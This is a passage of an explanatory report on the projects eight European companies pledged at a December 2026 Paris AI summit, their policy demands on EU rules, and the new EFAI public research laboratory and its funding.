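| Computing capacity in Europe | Mistral, ASML | None | None |
| Chip design centres for cars, aerospace and robotics | BMW, Siemens, Airbus, ASML | 2028 for the first designs | None, but private money |
| Lower-emission aircraft | Airbus, Mistral | None | None |
| AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulation | BMW, Mistral, Siemens | None | None |

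The press reports also give no site, legal form or governing body for any of the four projects. Kitson wrote that the companies had not yet settled their funding plans or the details of how they would carry out the projects.

### Computing capacity

Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity to "power cutting-edge AI models and anchor critical AI infrastructures", the Élysée said, as reported by Hürriyet Daily News. The work is well understood but expensive. Processors share the work of training a model and constantly exchange results, so they need an especially fast network in which no slow link holds up the others.

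Mistral already builds data centres. ASML does not, so it will probably contribute as an investor or a customer.

ASML became a customer in August 2026, when Mistral began selling computing capacity it had not yet built. ASML and four others agreed to buy Mistral's "European Compute Units", which they can exchange for computing services once the data centres open. The other buyers were Amadeus (travel software), Capgemini (IT consulting), CMA CGM (shipping) and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. The buyers commit for around five years and cannot leave early, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026).

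These contracts make it easier for Mistral to borrow, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from. The customers bear the risk that the data centres open late. Stanciuc pointed out that an order from an investor reveals less about the market than an order from an unconnected company. That applies to ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which has its own reasons to want Mistral to succeed.

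It is unclear whether the summit project extends the August deal. ASML may be buying more capacity or investing in data centres directly, or it may have presented its August order again with Macron and Jetten present. How much the summit added depends largely on which of these is true, and that should become clear once either company publishes a contract value.

Macron had named a much more ambitious target two and a half weeks earlier, on 15 November, when he said he wanted one gigawatt of capacity before the end of 2028. This would take about €50 billion over five years. He said it would let Mistral stay in the competition or even go further, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). In August, Mistral had planned to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030.

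One gigawatt is almost 23 times the power capacity of the data centre that Mistral is building at Bruyères-le-Châtel. It would power 400,000 to 500,000 processors, assuming each needs 2 to 2.5 kilowatts including cooling. The €50 billion is nearly 17 times what Mistral raised from investors in September.

Macron also wanted to reserve part of Europe's computing capacity for European users, and he mentioned two public or partly public funds as sources of capital. Press accounts of the pledge do not connect the gigawatt or the €50 billion to the project by Mistral and ASML, so these figures are best read as Macron's ambition until the companies adopt them.

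### Chip design centres

BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML are "committing to create large chip design centers", according to Hürriyet Daily News. The centres would develop high-performance chips for AI in cars, aircraft and robots.

Designing a chip starts with deciding what it must do and how much power it may use. Engineers then describe its circuits in a specialised programming language and test the description in simulation, since a mistake in a finished chip can take months to correct. After that, software works out where to put billions of transistors and how to wire them together. The designers send the resulting files to a factory.

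The chips in a car or robot are used differently from those in a data centre. They run an already trained model and must do so on little electricity. They also have to produce results within milliseconds, because a car that detects a pedestrian cannot wait for an answer from a distant server. And they must survive years of heat, frost and vibration.

The main reason to share the work is cost. Designing an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of euros before the first sale. Suppose a design costs €300 million and each car or aircraft uses one chip. BMW sells about 2.5 million cars a year, so over five years the design would cost €24 per car. Airbus delivers fewer than 1,000 airliners a year, so the same design would cost more than €60,000 per aircraft. Airbus therefore has much more to gain from sharing than BMW does.

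Aircraft and cars must meet different safety standards, so a chip that suits both might cost more, or take longer to approve, than one made only for cars. BMW's newest electric cars already use driver-assistance chips from the American company Qualcomm, and a European design would have to match those on price and performance.

Siemens has an obvious role because it is one of the world's three main suppliers of chip design software. The other two, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Much of Siemens's chip design business is also American, because it grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017. In 2025 the US government briefly restricted sales of such software to China, including sales by Siemens. European ownership would therefore not fully protect the centres' design tools from US restrictions.

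ASML's role is harder to guess, because chip design is not its business. It could advise on which designs factories can make reliably, and it might want chips for its own machines.

The plan seems to overlap with a proposal by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI. He wants one privately funded chip design centre that would combine the needs of the robotics, defence, aerospace and automotive industries. Kitson counts the proposal among the strategies approved in Paris, although the Élysée spoke of several centres and did not mention defence.

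Kitson's article also gives two versions of the timetable. In the text, the centre is due to produce its first designs by 2028, but in the line under the headline, it is due to open by then. An advanced chip often takes two years or more to design, so on the second timetable the first designs would be ready in about 2030. Even on the faster timetable, a factory would have to make the chips and carmakers would have to test them before putting them in cars.

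Snabe's involvement also gives his critics a concrete example. Siemens, whose supervisory board he chairs, has signed up to the chip project and sells the kind of software that the centres would need. This is less serious with private funding than it would be with a subsidy, because the companies would be risking their own money, but he could still recommend public policies that help the centres.

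The EU and national governments already pay for other work on chip design. The European Chip Design Platform opened on 4 November 2026 and is meant to mobilise €525 million for a new generation of design companies (European Commission, *€525 million investment set to drive new generation*). In September, Germany's innovation agency SPRIND and its new Dutch counterpart NADI launched a €40 million challenge to cut the time for designing an AI chip from years to weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI*). Neither programme appears to be part of the companies' project, but if the challenge succeeds, the centres could produce chips for small markets such as aviation much more cheaply.

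### How a learned model can replace a simulation

The car and aircraft projects both depend on surrogate modelling, which engineers use when a conventional simulation is accurate but too slow to run as often as they would like.

A crash simulation shows why they are slow. The software divides the car body into millions of small pieces, called elements, and calculates the forces on each one. It then moves the elements slightly and repeats the calculation for the next time step. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so it crosses a 5-millimetre element in one millionth of a second. A crash lasts about a tenth of a second, so the simulation needs about 100,000 steps. With 10 million elements, that means about a trillion element updates, which can take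 many hours on a large computer.

A surrogate model learns from simulations that engineers have already run. Each example pairs a design (the shape, materials and speed of impact) with its simulated result (how the body deformed and how hard the passengers were thrown forward). Training brings the model's predictions close to the simulated results by making the average of (*g(x)* − *f(x)*)² as small as possible, where *f(x)* is the simulator's result for design *x* and *g(x)* is the model's prediction.

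The finished model estimates the result directly from the design, often in seconds, without calculating the 100,000 steps. Engineers can then try thousands of variations and check the most promising ones with the full simulation. They can also add the new results to the training data to improve the model in the areas that interest them most.

The main weakness is that the model may be wrong about designs unlike any it has learned from. A model that has seen only petrol cars could misjudge an electric car with a heavy battery under the floor. Crashes are especially hard to predict because a small change in the thickness of a metal beam can make it fold completely differently. The model may predict something between the two outcomes, which would never happen in a real car, so surrogate models are much better suited to choosing designs than to proving them safe.

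### The car project

BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for "vehicle design, testing and safety simulations", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. BMW and Mistral had been working on crash simulation since their agreement in May, and BMW's archive of past simulations can supply some of the training data. The summit project appears to extend that work to more of the design process, with Siemens as an additional partner.

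Siemens can contribute software and customers. It sells conventional simulation programs, and in 2025 it bought Altair, an American engineering software company whose products include a crash simulator. In January 2026, it announced software for building digital twins, which are computer models of real products or factories on which engineers can test changes (Siemens, 2026). PepsiCo was already using the software to simulate upgrades to its American plants.

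In the same announcement, Siemens expanded a partnership with NVIDIA to build what the two companies call an Industrial AI Operating System, meant to cover everything from product design to supply chains. So Siemens has an American partner for work quite similar to its European project. That makes commercial sense, but it also means Siemens could meet its commitment to Mistral while selling mostly NVIDIA-based products.

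The biggest open question is who may use the finished models. BMW would benefit from keeping them to itself, because faster development would give it an advantage over other carmakers. Siemens and Mistral would earn more by selling them to the whole industry. If BMW gets exclusive use, the project may help BMW without doing much for Europe's car industry. The partners could compromise by selling a general model that each carmaker then trains further on its own data.

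AI can reduce the number of prototypes that fail, but regulators also limit how much time it can save. It cannot yet replace the official tests, in which carmakers have to crash real cars to get a new model approved.

### The aircraft project

Airbus and Mistral will use AI in the "design, certification and production" of the next generation of lower-emission aircraft. The phrase is the Élysée's, as quoted in Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*, a Romanian version of the AFP report. English reports left out certification and production, which makes the project sound narrower than it is.

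The most obvious use for a surrogate model in design is predicting airflow. An aircraft in steady flight needs enough thrust to balance its drag, so reducing drag by 1% saves roughly 1% of the fuel. To calculate drag, engineers divide the air around the aircraft into cells and solve equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each one.

Turbulence makes this very hard because it contains swirls of all sizes, from metres down to fractions of a millimetre. The number of cells needed to capture them all grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power of 9/4. The Reynolds number compares the momentum of the moving air with its viscosity, and is about 50 million for an airliner's wing. A complete calculation would therefore need more than 10¹⁷ cells, far too many for any computer. Engineers instead use simplified equations that average out the smaller swirls and need perhaps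 100 million cells.

A surrogate model that imitates these simplified simulations can run much faster than they do, but it will also copy their errors. The simulations work well for cruising flight and less well when the air starts to separate from the wing, as it does near a stall. Airbus has wind-tunnel measurements and flight data that could help correct the errors, and this data may be its most valuable contribution to the project.

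To have an airliner certified to carry passengers, Airbus must show the EU's aviation safety agency that the plane meets a long list of requirements, each supported by analyses or tests. This takes years and produces an enormous amount of paperwork. A language model could match requirements with evidence, find gaps and draft documents, similar to the work Mistral's models already do for other businesses. Engineers would still have to check the results and take responsibility for them.

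Airbus was already a Mistral customer before the project. The project may take a long time to show results. Airbus said in 2025 that it aimed to have a successor to its A320 family of airliners in service in the second half of the 2030s. If the Élysée meant that aircraft, AI could affect its design within a few years, but passengers would not fly in it for about a decade.

### Ericsson, Nokia and SAP

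Ericsson, Nokia and SAP do not appear in any of the four projects the press described. Fouquet spoke of eight projects, so some of the other four probably involve these companies, but they may have only promised to cooperate in general terms.

SAP's most likely partner is Mistral. The two companies announced a partnership on "sovereign" services at a summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, according to SpaceDaily. SAP holds its customers' business records, and Mistral's models can run on computers those customers control, so the two could sell AI services to companies and governments that don't want to send their data to an American cloud provider. A summit project would probably extend that partnership.

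Ericsson and Nokia are more of a puzzle. In September, the joint statement from the Government of the Netherlands listed telecommunications and connected vehicles among French and Dutch priorities, so a project on networks for robots or self-driving vehicles would have fitted well. But Ericsson and Nokia compete for the same customers, which makes joint work legally delicate. EU competition rules automatically exempt joint research by competitors only when their combined market share is 25% or less, and the two companies together sell far more than a quarter of Europe's mobile network equipment. They could still work together, but their lawyers would have to justify it case by case. Each could more easily work with a company from another industry.

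### How binding is the pledge?

The pledge seems to have little or no legal force. Unlike a contract, the pledge as reported in the press doesn't set out what each party has to do or what happens if it fails. If BMW decided in 2027 not to help pay for a chip design centre, nothing in the published wording would let Airbus or the French government sue it.

Some commitments are worded more firmly than others. Four companies are "committing to create" the chip design centres. Mistral and ASML "will develop" computing capacity, while Airbus and Mistral "will work" on aircraft. The Élysée's press officers and AFP's translators probably introduced these differences, so the wording is weak evidence of how firmly each company is committed. Euronews made the pledge sound even looser, as a promise to "speed up AI development in Europe", which the companies could keep without working together.

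The Élysée wanted the summit to demonstrate Europe's ability to launch concrete projects, according to its account of the day. Fouquet was more cautious. The companies still have to develop their projects over the coming months, so they have agreed on what to work on, but not necessarily on how much to spend.

The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) is another reason for caution. A chapter called "Conditions for success" comes right after the one on the industrial projects. The companies also want changes in European policy, so they could blame governments if the projects stall.

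Several of the same companies have made much firmer commitments. ASML's August order for computing capacity runs for about five years with no early exit. BMW, SAP and Siemens founded a joint company for the Catena-X data network. When ASML invested in Mistral in 2025, it published the price and the size of its stake. The companies may well sign binding agreements for the summit projects later.

Stock market rules offer a way to check. Every company in the group except Mistral is publicly traded, and EU law requires such companies to quickly publish information likely to move their share price. A very large investment would probably have to be disclosed. A smaller one might not, because ASML or Siemens could spend €100 million without investors taking much notice.

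The pledge puts some pressure on the companies. They made it in front of the French president, the Dutch prime minister and the president of the European Commission, whose help they want on regulation, mergers and public purchasing. Breaking it would be embarrassing and could lose them goodwill. The pledge is also more specific than anything the group had offered before. In the opinion piece that ASML released in May, the seven chief executives wrote only, "We stand ready to do our part". In Paris the companies committed to particular projects with named partners, so people will at least be able to tell whether those projects happen.

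### The projects of the 80 other companies

About 80 other companies, both small and large according to Income Magazine, presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. That averages around €100 million and two or three companies per project, but a single large data centre might account for much of the total value.

The reports do not list the companies or explain what the €3 billion includes. It could be new private investment, or include public subsidies and spending the companies had already planned. The period matters too, since €3 billion is a much smaller effort over ten years than over two.

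The closest comparison is the digital sovereignty summit of November 2025, where companies announced 18 partnerships with a combined investment of €1 billion, according to SpaceDaily. The Paris total is about three times as large. If both figures are reliable, companies are announcing more investment at these events than they did a year ago. But organisers have a strong incentive to collect as many announcements as possible, so some of the increase may only reflect better preparation.

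### The €150 billion estimate

The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP from 2030 to 2035. This figure is the top of a range. The press reports do not give the bottom of the range, name the economists who calculated the figure, or describe their method.

EU GDP is currently between €18 trillion and €19 trillion a year, according to Eurostat, so €150 billion would be about 0.8% of it. The share would be lower by the time the gains arrived. If GDP grows by 3% a year including inflation, €150 billion would be 0.7% of GDP in 2030 (over €21 trillion) and 0.6% in 2035 (nearly €25 trillion).

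That is large compared with some estimates for AI as a whole. *AI and Productivity in Europe*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Florian Misch and three co-authors, estimated that AI would raise European productivity by about 1% in total over five years. In 2024, the American economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add roughly 1% to 1.5% to US output over ten years. The eight companies' projects alone would produce most of the gain that the IMF paper estimated for all uses of AI in Europe.

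Other economists have been far more optimistic. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. If Europe gained that much, the eight companies' projects would need to account for only about a ninth of the gain to reach €150 billion. The cautious estimates also date from before the AI agents of 2026, which can do much more than the systems Acemoglu and the IMF had evidence on. Those estimates may well be too low, so that total is not impossible.

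It is still hard to see how these projects would add €150 billion to GDP. The eight companies' annual results for 2025 add up to about €400 billion in worldwide revenue, less than the total that the seven without BMW gave in their May appeal. GDP counts value added, which is revenue minus what a company buys from others, and in manufacturing that is often around a third of revenue. If that ratio holds for the eight, they now add about €130 billion a year, some of it outside Europe. They would have to more than double that to produce the extra €150 billion on their own, so most of the gain would have to come from other businesses that used their computing capacity, chips and models.

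The timing is difficult too. The first chip designs are due in 2028 at the earliest, and a new airliner might not enter service until after 2035. Computing capacity and the car models could have an effect sooner, so the estimate presumably relies heavily on them.

A more basic problem is what the presidency assumed would happen without the projects. Suppose a German machine builder uses Mistral's computing capacity to run AI and becomes more productive. If it would otherwise have rented capacity from Amazon or Microsoft and become just as productive, Mistral's project has added only the income that stays in Europe because the supplier is European. If it would otherwise have had no access to AI, the project has added the whole productivity gain. An estimate based on the second case could be many times larger than one based on the first. American cloud services are widely available in Europe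 today, so the high figure makes most sense as a forecast for a world in which the United States restricts access to them.

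## What did Macron and the companies ask Europe to do?

Macron asked governments and private investors to invest in AI faster. He has also spent much of 2026 asking Europeans to buy European technology. The companies want money and customers too, along with looser rules on AI, data and mergers. Most of this depends on decisions by the EU institutions and the 27 member governments, which neither Macron nor the companies can make on their own.

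### Macron's requests

In his closing statement on 2 December, Macron said there was "no other choice for Europeans" but to accelerate, Hürriyet Daily News reported. This is a political judgement that not everyone present fully shared. Von der Leyen had argued in September that Europe could gain the most from frontier AI without developing it. That is another option, though a riskier one if Europe can suddenly lose access to foreign models.

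The next day Macron called for more public and private investment in AI, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He was probably speaking at the Adopt AI congress. In November he had already set a target of one gigawatt of computing capacity, at a cost of about €50 billion. Njeh reported that he had also called then for a common European strategy for building data centres and said he would defend his plans in the negotiations on the next EU budget.

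That budget runs from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed setting aside roughly €50 billion of it for all digital technology. Macron's gigawatt would use up nearly all of that sum, so private lenders and investors would have to pay for most of the project. Every member government must also approve the budget, including several that want to spend less.

On 3 December Macron also warned companies against replacing junior employees with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Junior lawyers, programmers and engineers learn by doing the routine work that AI does most cheaply. A company that stops hiring them saves money at once but runs short of experienced staff years later. Each company is also tempted to let others train juniors and then hire the people they trained. A president's warning does little to change that incentive, and Macron doesn't seem to have proposed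 a subsidy or a rule to go with it.

The organisers of Adopt AI had made a similar promise on behalf of business. Artefact's *A Manifesto and Call from Europe's Leaders for the Adoption of AI* commits European companies to using AI to enhance their employees' work, and says the race to adopt it "must not be pursued at any cost". It also asks public authorities for a coordinated strategy to encourage adoption. Artefact is a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, so it would benefit from such a strategy.

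Macron made his fullest recent case for European purchasing in June, at the end of the VivaTech fair. He asked his audience to "prefer European tech" and to support open-source software, which anyone may inspect, copy and modify (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). The two requests can lead to different choices. A European company can run an American open-source program on its own computers for as long as it likes, which protects it against a cut-off but earns nothing for a European supplier. In their September statement, France and the Netherlands came closer to the aim of helping European suppliers, calling for EU policy to "reward value creation in the single market" (Government of the Netherlands).

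Macron had already obtained much of what he wanted on simpler rules. In November 2025, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the EU has since granted at least that. His remarks in Paris, as the press reported them, were about speed and money. His term ends in May 2027. He can still influence the EU budget before then, but his successor will have to decide how much the French state buys from European suppliers.

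### The Paris call

The Paris call turns the projects into an argument for policy changes. The Élysée published it in four chapters:

1. A shared ambition
2. Industrial projects show both the opportunity and the challenge
3. Conditions for success
4. A joint call for action

The second title presents the projects as evidence of what Europe can do and of what stands in its way.

"Joint" implies that more than one party backed the call, most likely both companies and governments, but press accounts of the summit did not list any signatories. If only the companies signed, the call is a petition that the French president agreed to publish. If governments also signed, they have accepted that the projects depend partly on their own decisions, and the companies can hold them to that.

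González reported that the large companies in Paris wanted faster bureaucracy and more resources for technology infrastructure. Both requests are consistent with the appeal that seven of the eight companies had published in May. That appeal is the best guide to what they consider necessary for success.

### The demands of May 2026

In the May appeal, released by Ericsson, the seven chief executives wanted digital rules to act as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". A guardrail sets a limit, such as a ban on unsafe products, and lets the company decide how to stay within it. A detailed requirement also prescribes the method, such as which documents to keep and which tests to run. Guardrails adapt better to new technology, but they leave small companies less certain whether they have done enough and give courts less to check.

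The other demands were broader. The executives wanted public support for "breakthrough flagship projects", more use of "trusted technology" and closer links between civilian and military research. They also asked for a trade policy that would protect European interests without closing foreign markets to their companies. They did not name any law they wanted to repeal. The main demands need decisions from different people:

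| Demand | Who can grant it |
|---|---|
| Simpler rules on AI and data | The Commission proposes changes; the European Parliament and member governments adopt them |
| Easier mergers | The Commission can rewrite its guidelines alone, but not the law behind them |
| Public support for flagship projects | National governments and the EU budget, with the Commission policing state aid |
| A single market for savings and investment | Mostly member governments, which control taxes and much of insolvency law |
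| A regular forum with political leaders | The Commission's president, who granted it within weeks |

The February 2025 alliance of 60 companies had already asked for drastic simplification of the rules, Agence Europe reported. When the seven repeated this demand, the EU was two days away from a provisional deal on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and leaves most others alone. High-risk systems fall in between, and their developers must assess risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

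The Digital Omnibus on AI gave those developers more time:

| Part of the AI Act | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | Choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, running critical infrastructure | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Safety functions in certain regulated products | Medical devices, lifts, toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
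| General-purpose models | Mistral's language models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Banned practices | Social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |

Lawmakers agreed to the delay because the European standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show that they complied. Without the delay, developers would have had to meet legal requirements before anyone had settled what those involved. Lawmakers also agreed to handle AI in industrial machinery mainly through the EU's separate machinery rules, so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two overlapping laws.

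The eight companies benefit unevenly. SAP sells software for recruiting and managing staff, which is one of the listed high-risk uses, so it gets 16 more months to comply. Siemens benefits from the change to the rules on machinery. Ericsson and Nokia may benefit where AI performs a safety function in running important networks. Mistral gains little as a developer of general models, because its main obligations in that role have applied since 2025.

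The delay hardly matters for the four projects that the press described. The AI Act does not treat data centres as high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include programs that help engineers design chips or wings. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the AI Act leaves the regulation of AI in those vehicles almost entirely to those laws. The Act is therefore unlikely to hold up the companies' crash simulator or aircraft project.

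### Freedom of contract over data

The companies' demand on data relates more closely to their plans. They asked for "the contractual freedom needed to create data spaces", which are networks such as Catena-X where companies exchange data on agreed terms.

The main law at issue is probably the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It gives the user of a connected product, such as a car or a factory machine, a right to the data the product generates. The user can have the manufacturer send that data to another company. For instance, a factory owner with a Siemens machine could have Siemens send the machine's data to an independent repair firm that predicts breakdowns more cheaply. The Data Act also cancels certain unfair contract terms that one company imposes on another.

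Manufacturers object that they pay for the sensors and software but may have to give valuable data, possibly including trade secrets, to a competitor. Roland Busch of Siemens called the law "toxic" for digital business models in a 2025 interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. If enough manufacturers agreed with him, they would collect less data, leaving less to train industrial AI on.

The Data Act already addresses part of this objection. It forbids users from using the data to build a competing product, and it lets manufacturers protect trade secrets. But it allows competing services, and Siemens hopes to grow in services.

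Freedom of contract also works best when both sides can refuse a deal. BMW can negotiate with Siemens as an equal, but a machine shop with 30 employees usually signs the standard contract. Without the Data Act, that contract could give the supplier sole control of the shop's data. The law moves bargaining power from machine makers to machine owners, which most European manufacturers are. Relaxing it would help some of the eight companies, but it could make industrial data harder for everyone else to obtain, including start-ups that want to train their own models.

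### What easier mergers would change

When two large companies want to merge, the Commission decides whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition". The guidelines it uses to judge mergers between competitors date from 2004 and start with a measure of concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares.

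If five phone operators each have 20% of a market, the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, it rises by 800 to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. Under the 2004 guidelines, the Commission is unlikely to object to a merger that leaves the index above 2,000 if the increase is less than 150, so it would need to look closely at this one. The companies could still argue that merging would make them more efficient, but it would be hard to prove, as they must, that consumers would benefit and that they could not get the same gains without merging.

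The Commission published draft merger guidelines in spring 2026, around the time of the companies' appeal. The draft gives more weight to scale, investment, innovation and resilience against supply shocks, so merging companies would have more ways to argue that a deal has benefits. It does not change the legal test, which is in a regulation that the Commission cannot amend alone. The Commission could still block a merger that would clearly raise prices.

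The Commission applied the old approach to Siemens in 2019, when it blocked the merger of the company's train business with Alstom, a French company. The two companies argued that they needed scale to compete with CRRC, China's state-owned train maker. The Commission replied that CRRC was unlikely to become a serious rival in Europe soon, and that the merger would make railways pay more for signalling and high-speed trains. Its forecast about CRRC has held up fairly well. CRRC has won few orders in the EU, and in 2024 it withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the Commission began investigating its subsidies. Alstom later grew anyway by buying the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier, with the Commission's approval.

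The Commission also rarely blocks mergers. It has prohibited only a few dozen of the more than 9,000 deals notified since 1990. This count understates the effect of the rules, because companies abandon some deals early and never try others, but it is low enough to make merger control an unlikely explanation for Europe's position in AI.

Ericsson and Nokia may have the most to gain from mergers between mobile operators, which are their customers, although none of the four projects requires a merger. Europe has dozens of operators, while the United States has three large ones, and many European operators earn too little to invest heavily in new networks. Larger operators might buy more equipment, but they might also charge more, since customers have less bargaining power with three operators to choose from than with four.

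### Are rules the main obstacle?

The strongest evidence for the companies' case is the fragmentation of the European market. In 2024, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that the barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. An American start-up can sell to more than 300 million people under largely the same business laws, while a European one faces different taxes, company laws and employment rules in each country. The IMF figures are rough, because the economists inferred the barriers from how little EU countries trade with each other, which is partly because of language and taste. But even if the true figure for services were half the estimate, it would be a serious handicap for a software company.

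Much of this burden comes from national governments. In August, von der Leyen told French business leaders that simplification would work only if governments stopped "gold-plating", or adding national requirements to EU rules. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, also said that the Commission's 12 simplification packages would save companies around €17 billion a year, including €6 billion from the six already agreed.

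€17 billion is less than 0.1% of the EU's GDP. The figure counts paperwork but not products that companies never launched because the rules deterred them, so the true gain could be considerably larger. But it would have to be far larger to compare with the shortage of capital. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, estimated in his 2024 report for the Commission that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment every year.

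The American companies that dominate Europe's cloud and AI markets have to follow EU rules when they sell there. If the rules alone were holding back AI, they should hold back the American companies too. The European companies' best reply is that American firms grew large at home under lighter rules and could then afford European lawyers. That is plausible, but Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006, long before the EU's main data protection law took effect in 2018 or the AI Act became law in 2024. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the larger causes of Europe's lag were weak capital markets, the incomplete single market, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent from abroad.

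Several prominent people in European AI also put funding first. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, joined the heads of the start-ups ElevenLabs and Lovable in asking for a dedicated AI allocation in the 2028–2034 EU budget, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026). Companies also face electricity costs, which no change to the AI Act would lower. Von der Leyen named energy prices first when she listed the shocks facing companies.

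Demand may be as important as either. Only about 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat. Lenders know that a data centre without customers is a bad investment, however cheap its electricity. Rules could be part of the reason adoption is low, if managers are unsure what the law allows, but a lack of skills and of obvious uses matters too.

The eight companies disagree about what Europe should put first. Mensch puts capital first. In the 2025 interview, Busch and Christian Klein of SAP argued that Europe should fix its data rules before investing in data centres. Each chief executive prioritised the shortage that most affects his own company. Mistral has to pay for processors, while Siemens and SAP already have plenty of money and want to do more with industrial data.

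A lack of capital, electricity and customers seems to limit computing capacity, the most expensive of the four projects, more than regulation does. Simpler rules could help Siemens and SAP sell industrial AI, and a more unified market would help nearly everyone. But relaxing the AI Act further would probably do little for the projects announced in Paris.

### What the rules protect

Because of the delay to the AI Act, someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protections that the original timetable promised, such as checks on the data behind the program. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but an applicant may never find out why the program rejected them. Records and human oversight make it possible to trace such mistakes. The shortage of technical standards was a good reason to delay the requirements, but it is a weaker reason to relax them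 once the standards exist.

The high-risk rules mostly cover how people use AI. Macron addressed the dangers of the most powerful models separately. On 9 November, governments, AI developers and researchers committed to concrete action on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The accompanying call for AI safety and security describes a shared responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", in the Élysée's English version.

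None of the chapter titles in the industrial call of 2 December mentions safety, though the chapter "Conditions for success" could easily cover it. Whether the call covers safety matters most for Mistral, which would face more of the safety obligations that governments and developers were discussing in November if its general models became more capable.

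## What is the European Future AI Initiative?

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a planned non-profit laboratory for open AI research. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission at the Paris summit. The founders want it to keep leading researchers in Europe, publish its findings and lead to new companies.

EFAI is separate from the eight companies' pledge. The companies want computing capacity, chips and engineering tools that they can use or sell, while EFAI's founders want research that may take much longer to become useful. The Élysée named two private partners, neither of which is one of the eight companies. They are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, which sells cloud computing, and AMD, NVIDIA's rival in AI chips. The Élysée introduced them with the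 word "including", so one of the eight could still be involved.

Mistral's absence is the most noticeable, because in October it backed another European research scheme, RAISE, which gives scientists access to AI tools. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Mistral among RAISE's first contributors, along with Nvidia and Google DeepMind. EFAI may compete with Mistral for researchers, and Mistral could use whatever EFAI publishes without paying for it.

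EFAI is easy to confuse with ELAI, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. ELAI is a virtual institute linking research centres in 17 countries, and it won a European Commission competition under RAISE in November, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The Commission also runs a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

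### The money

| Resource | Amount | Who provides it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | More than €1 billion | Public and private partners | Announced |
| Private money | €800 million over five years | Schwarz Digits, AMD and others | "Initial seed commitment" |
| Computing time | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | The participating countries | Planned |

The €800 million is probably part of the €1 billion. The Élysée said the first phase would provide €1 billion to start EFAI, and then welcomed the private commitment. If so, a little over €200 million has to come from elsewhere. Some of it may come from matching support, whose approval the Commission has promised to speed up. If the two sums were separate, EFAI would have more than €1.8 billion, and the governments would probably have advertised the higher total.

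Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from a FrenchWeb report, states that the seven countries are pooling more than €1 billion. This probably overstates the governments' contribution, since private partners seem to be supplying most of the money.

It is also hard to see how the €1 billion could include the computing time, which comes to 500 million GPU-hours over five years. At €2 an hour, a plausible price for renting a recent AI chip, that time alone would be worth €1 billion. The computing time is also the part of the offer that the governments have only said they are planning.

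The private commitment averages €160 million a year. If the lab spent all of it on staff who cost €300,000 each, it could employ about 530 people. That would make EFAI a large research institute with good salaries by European academic standards. It still could not match the highest offers from American AI companies, which run to millions of dollars a year for one researcher.

### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

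The annual allowance is enough to run about 11,400 GPUs day and night all year. In July 2025, well over a year before EFAI's launch, Elon Musk said his AI company, xAI, was training its models on 230,000 GPUs, about 20 times as many, at its Colossus site in Memphis.

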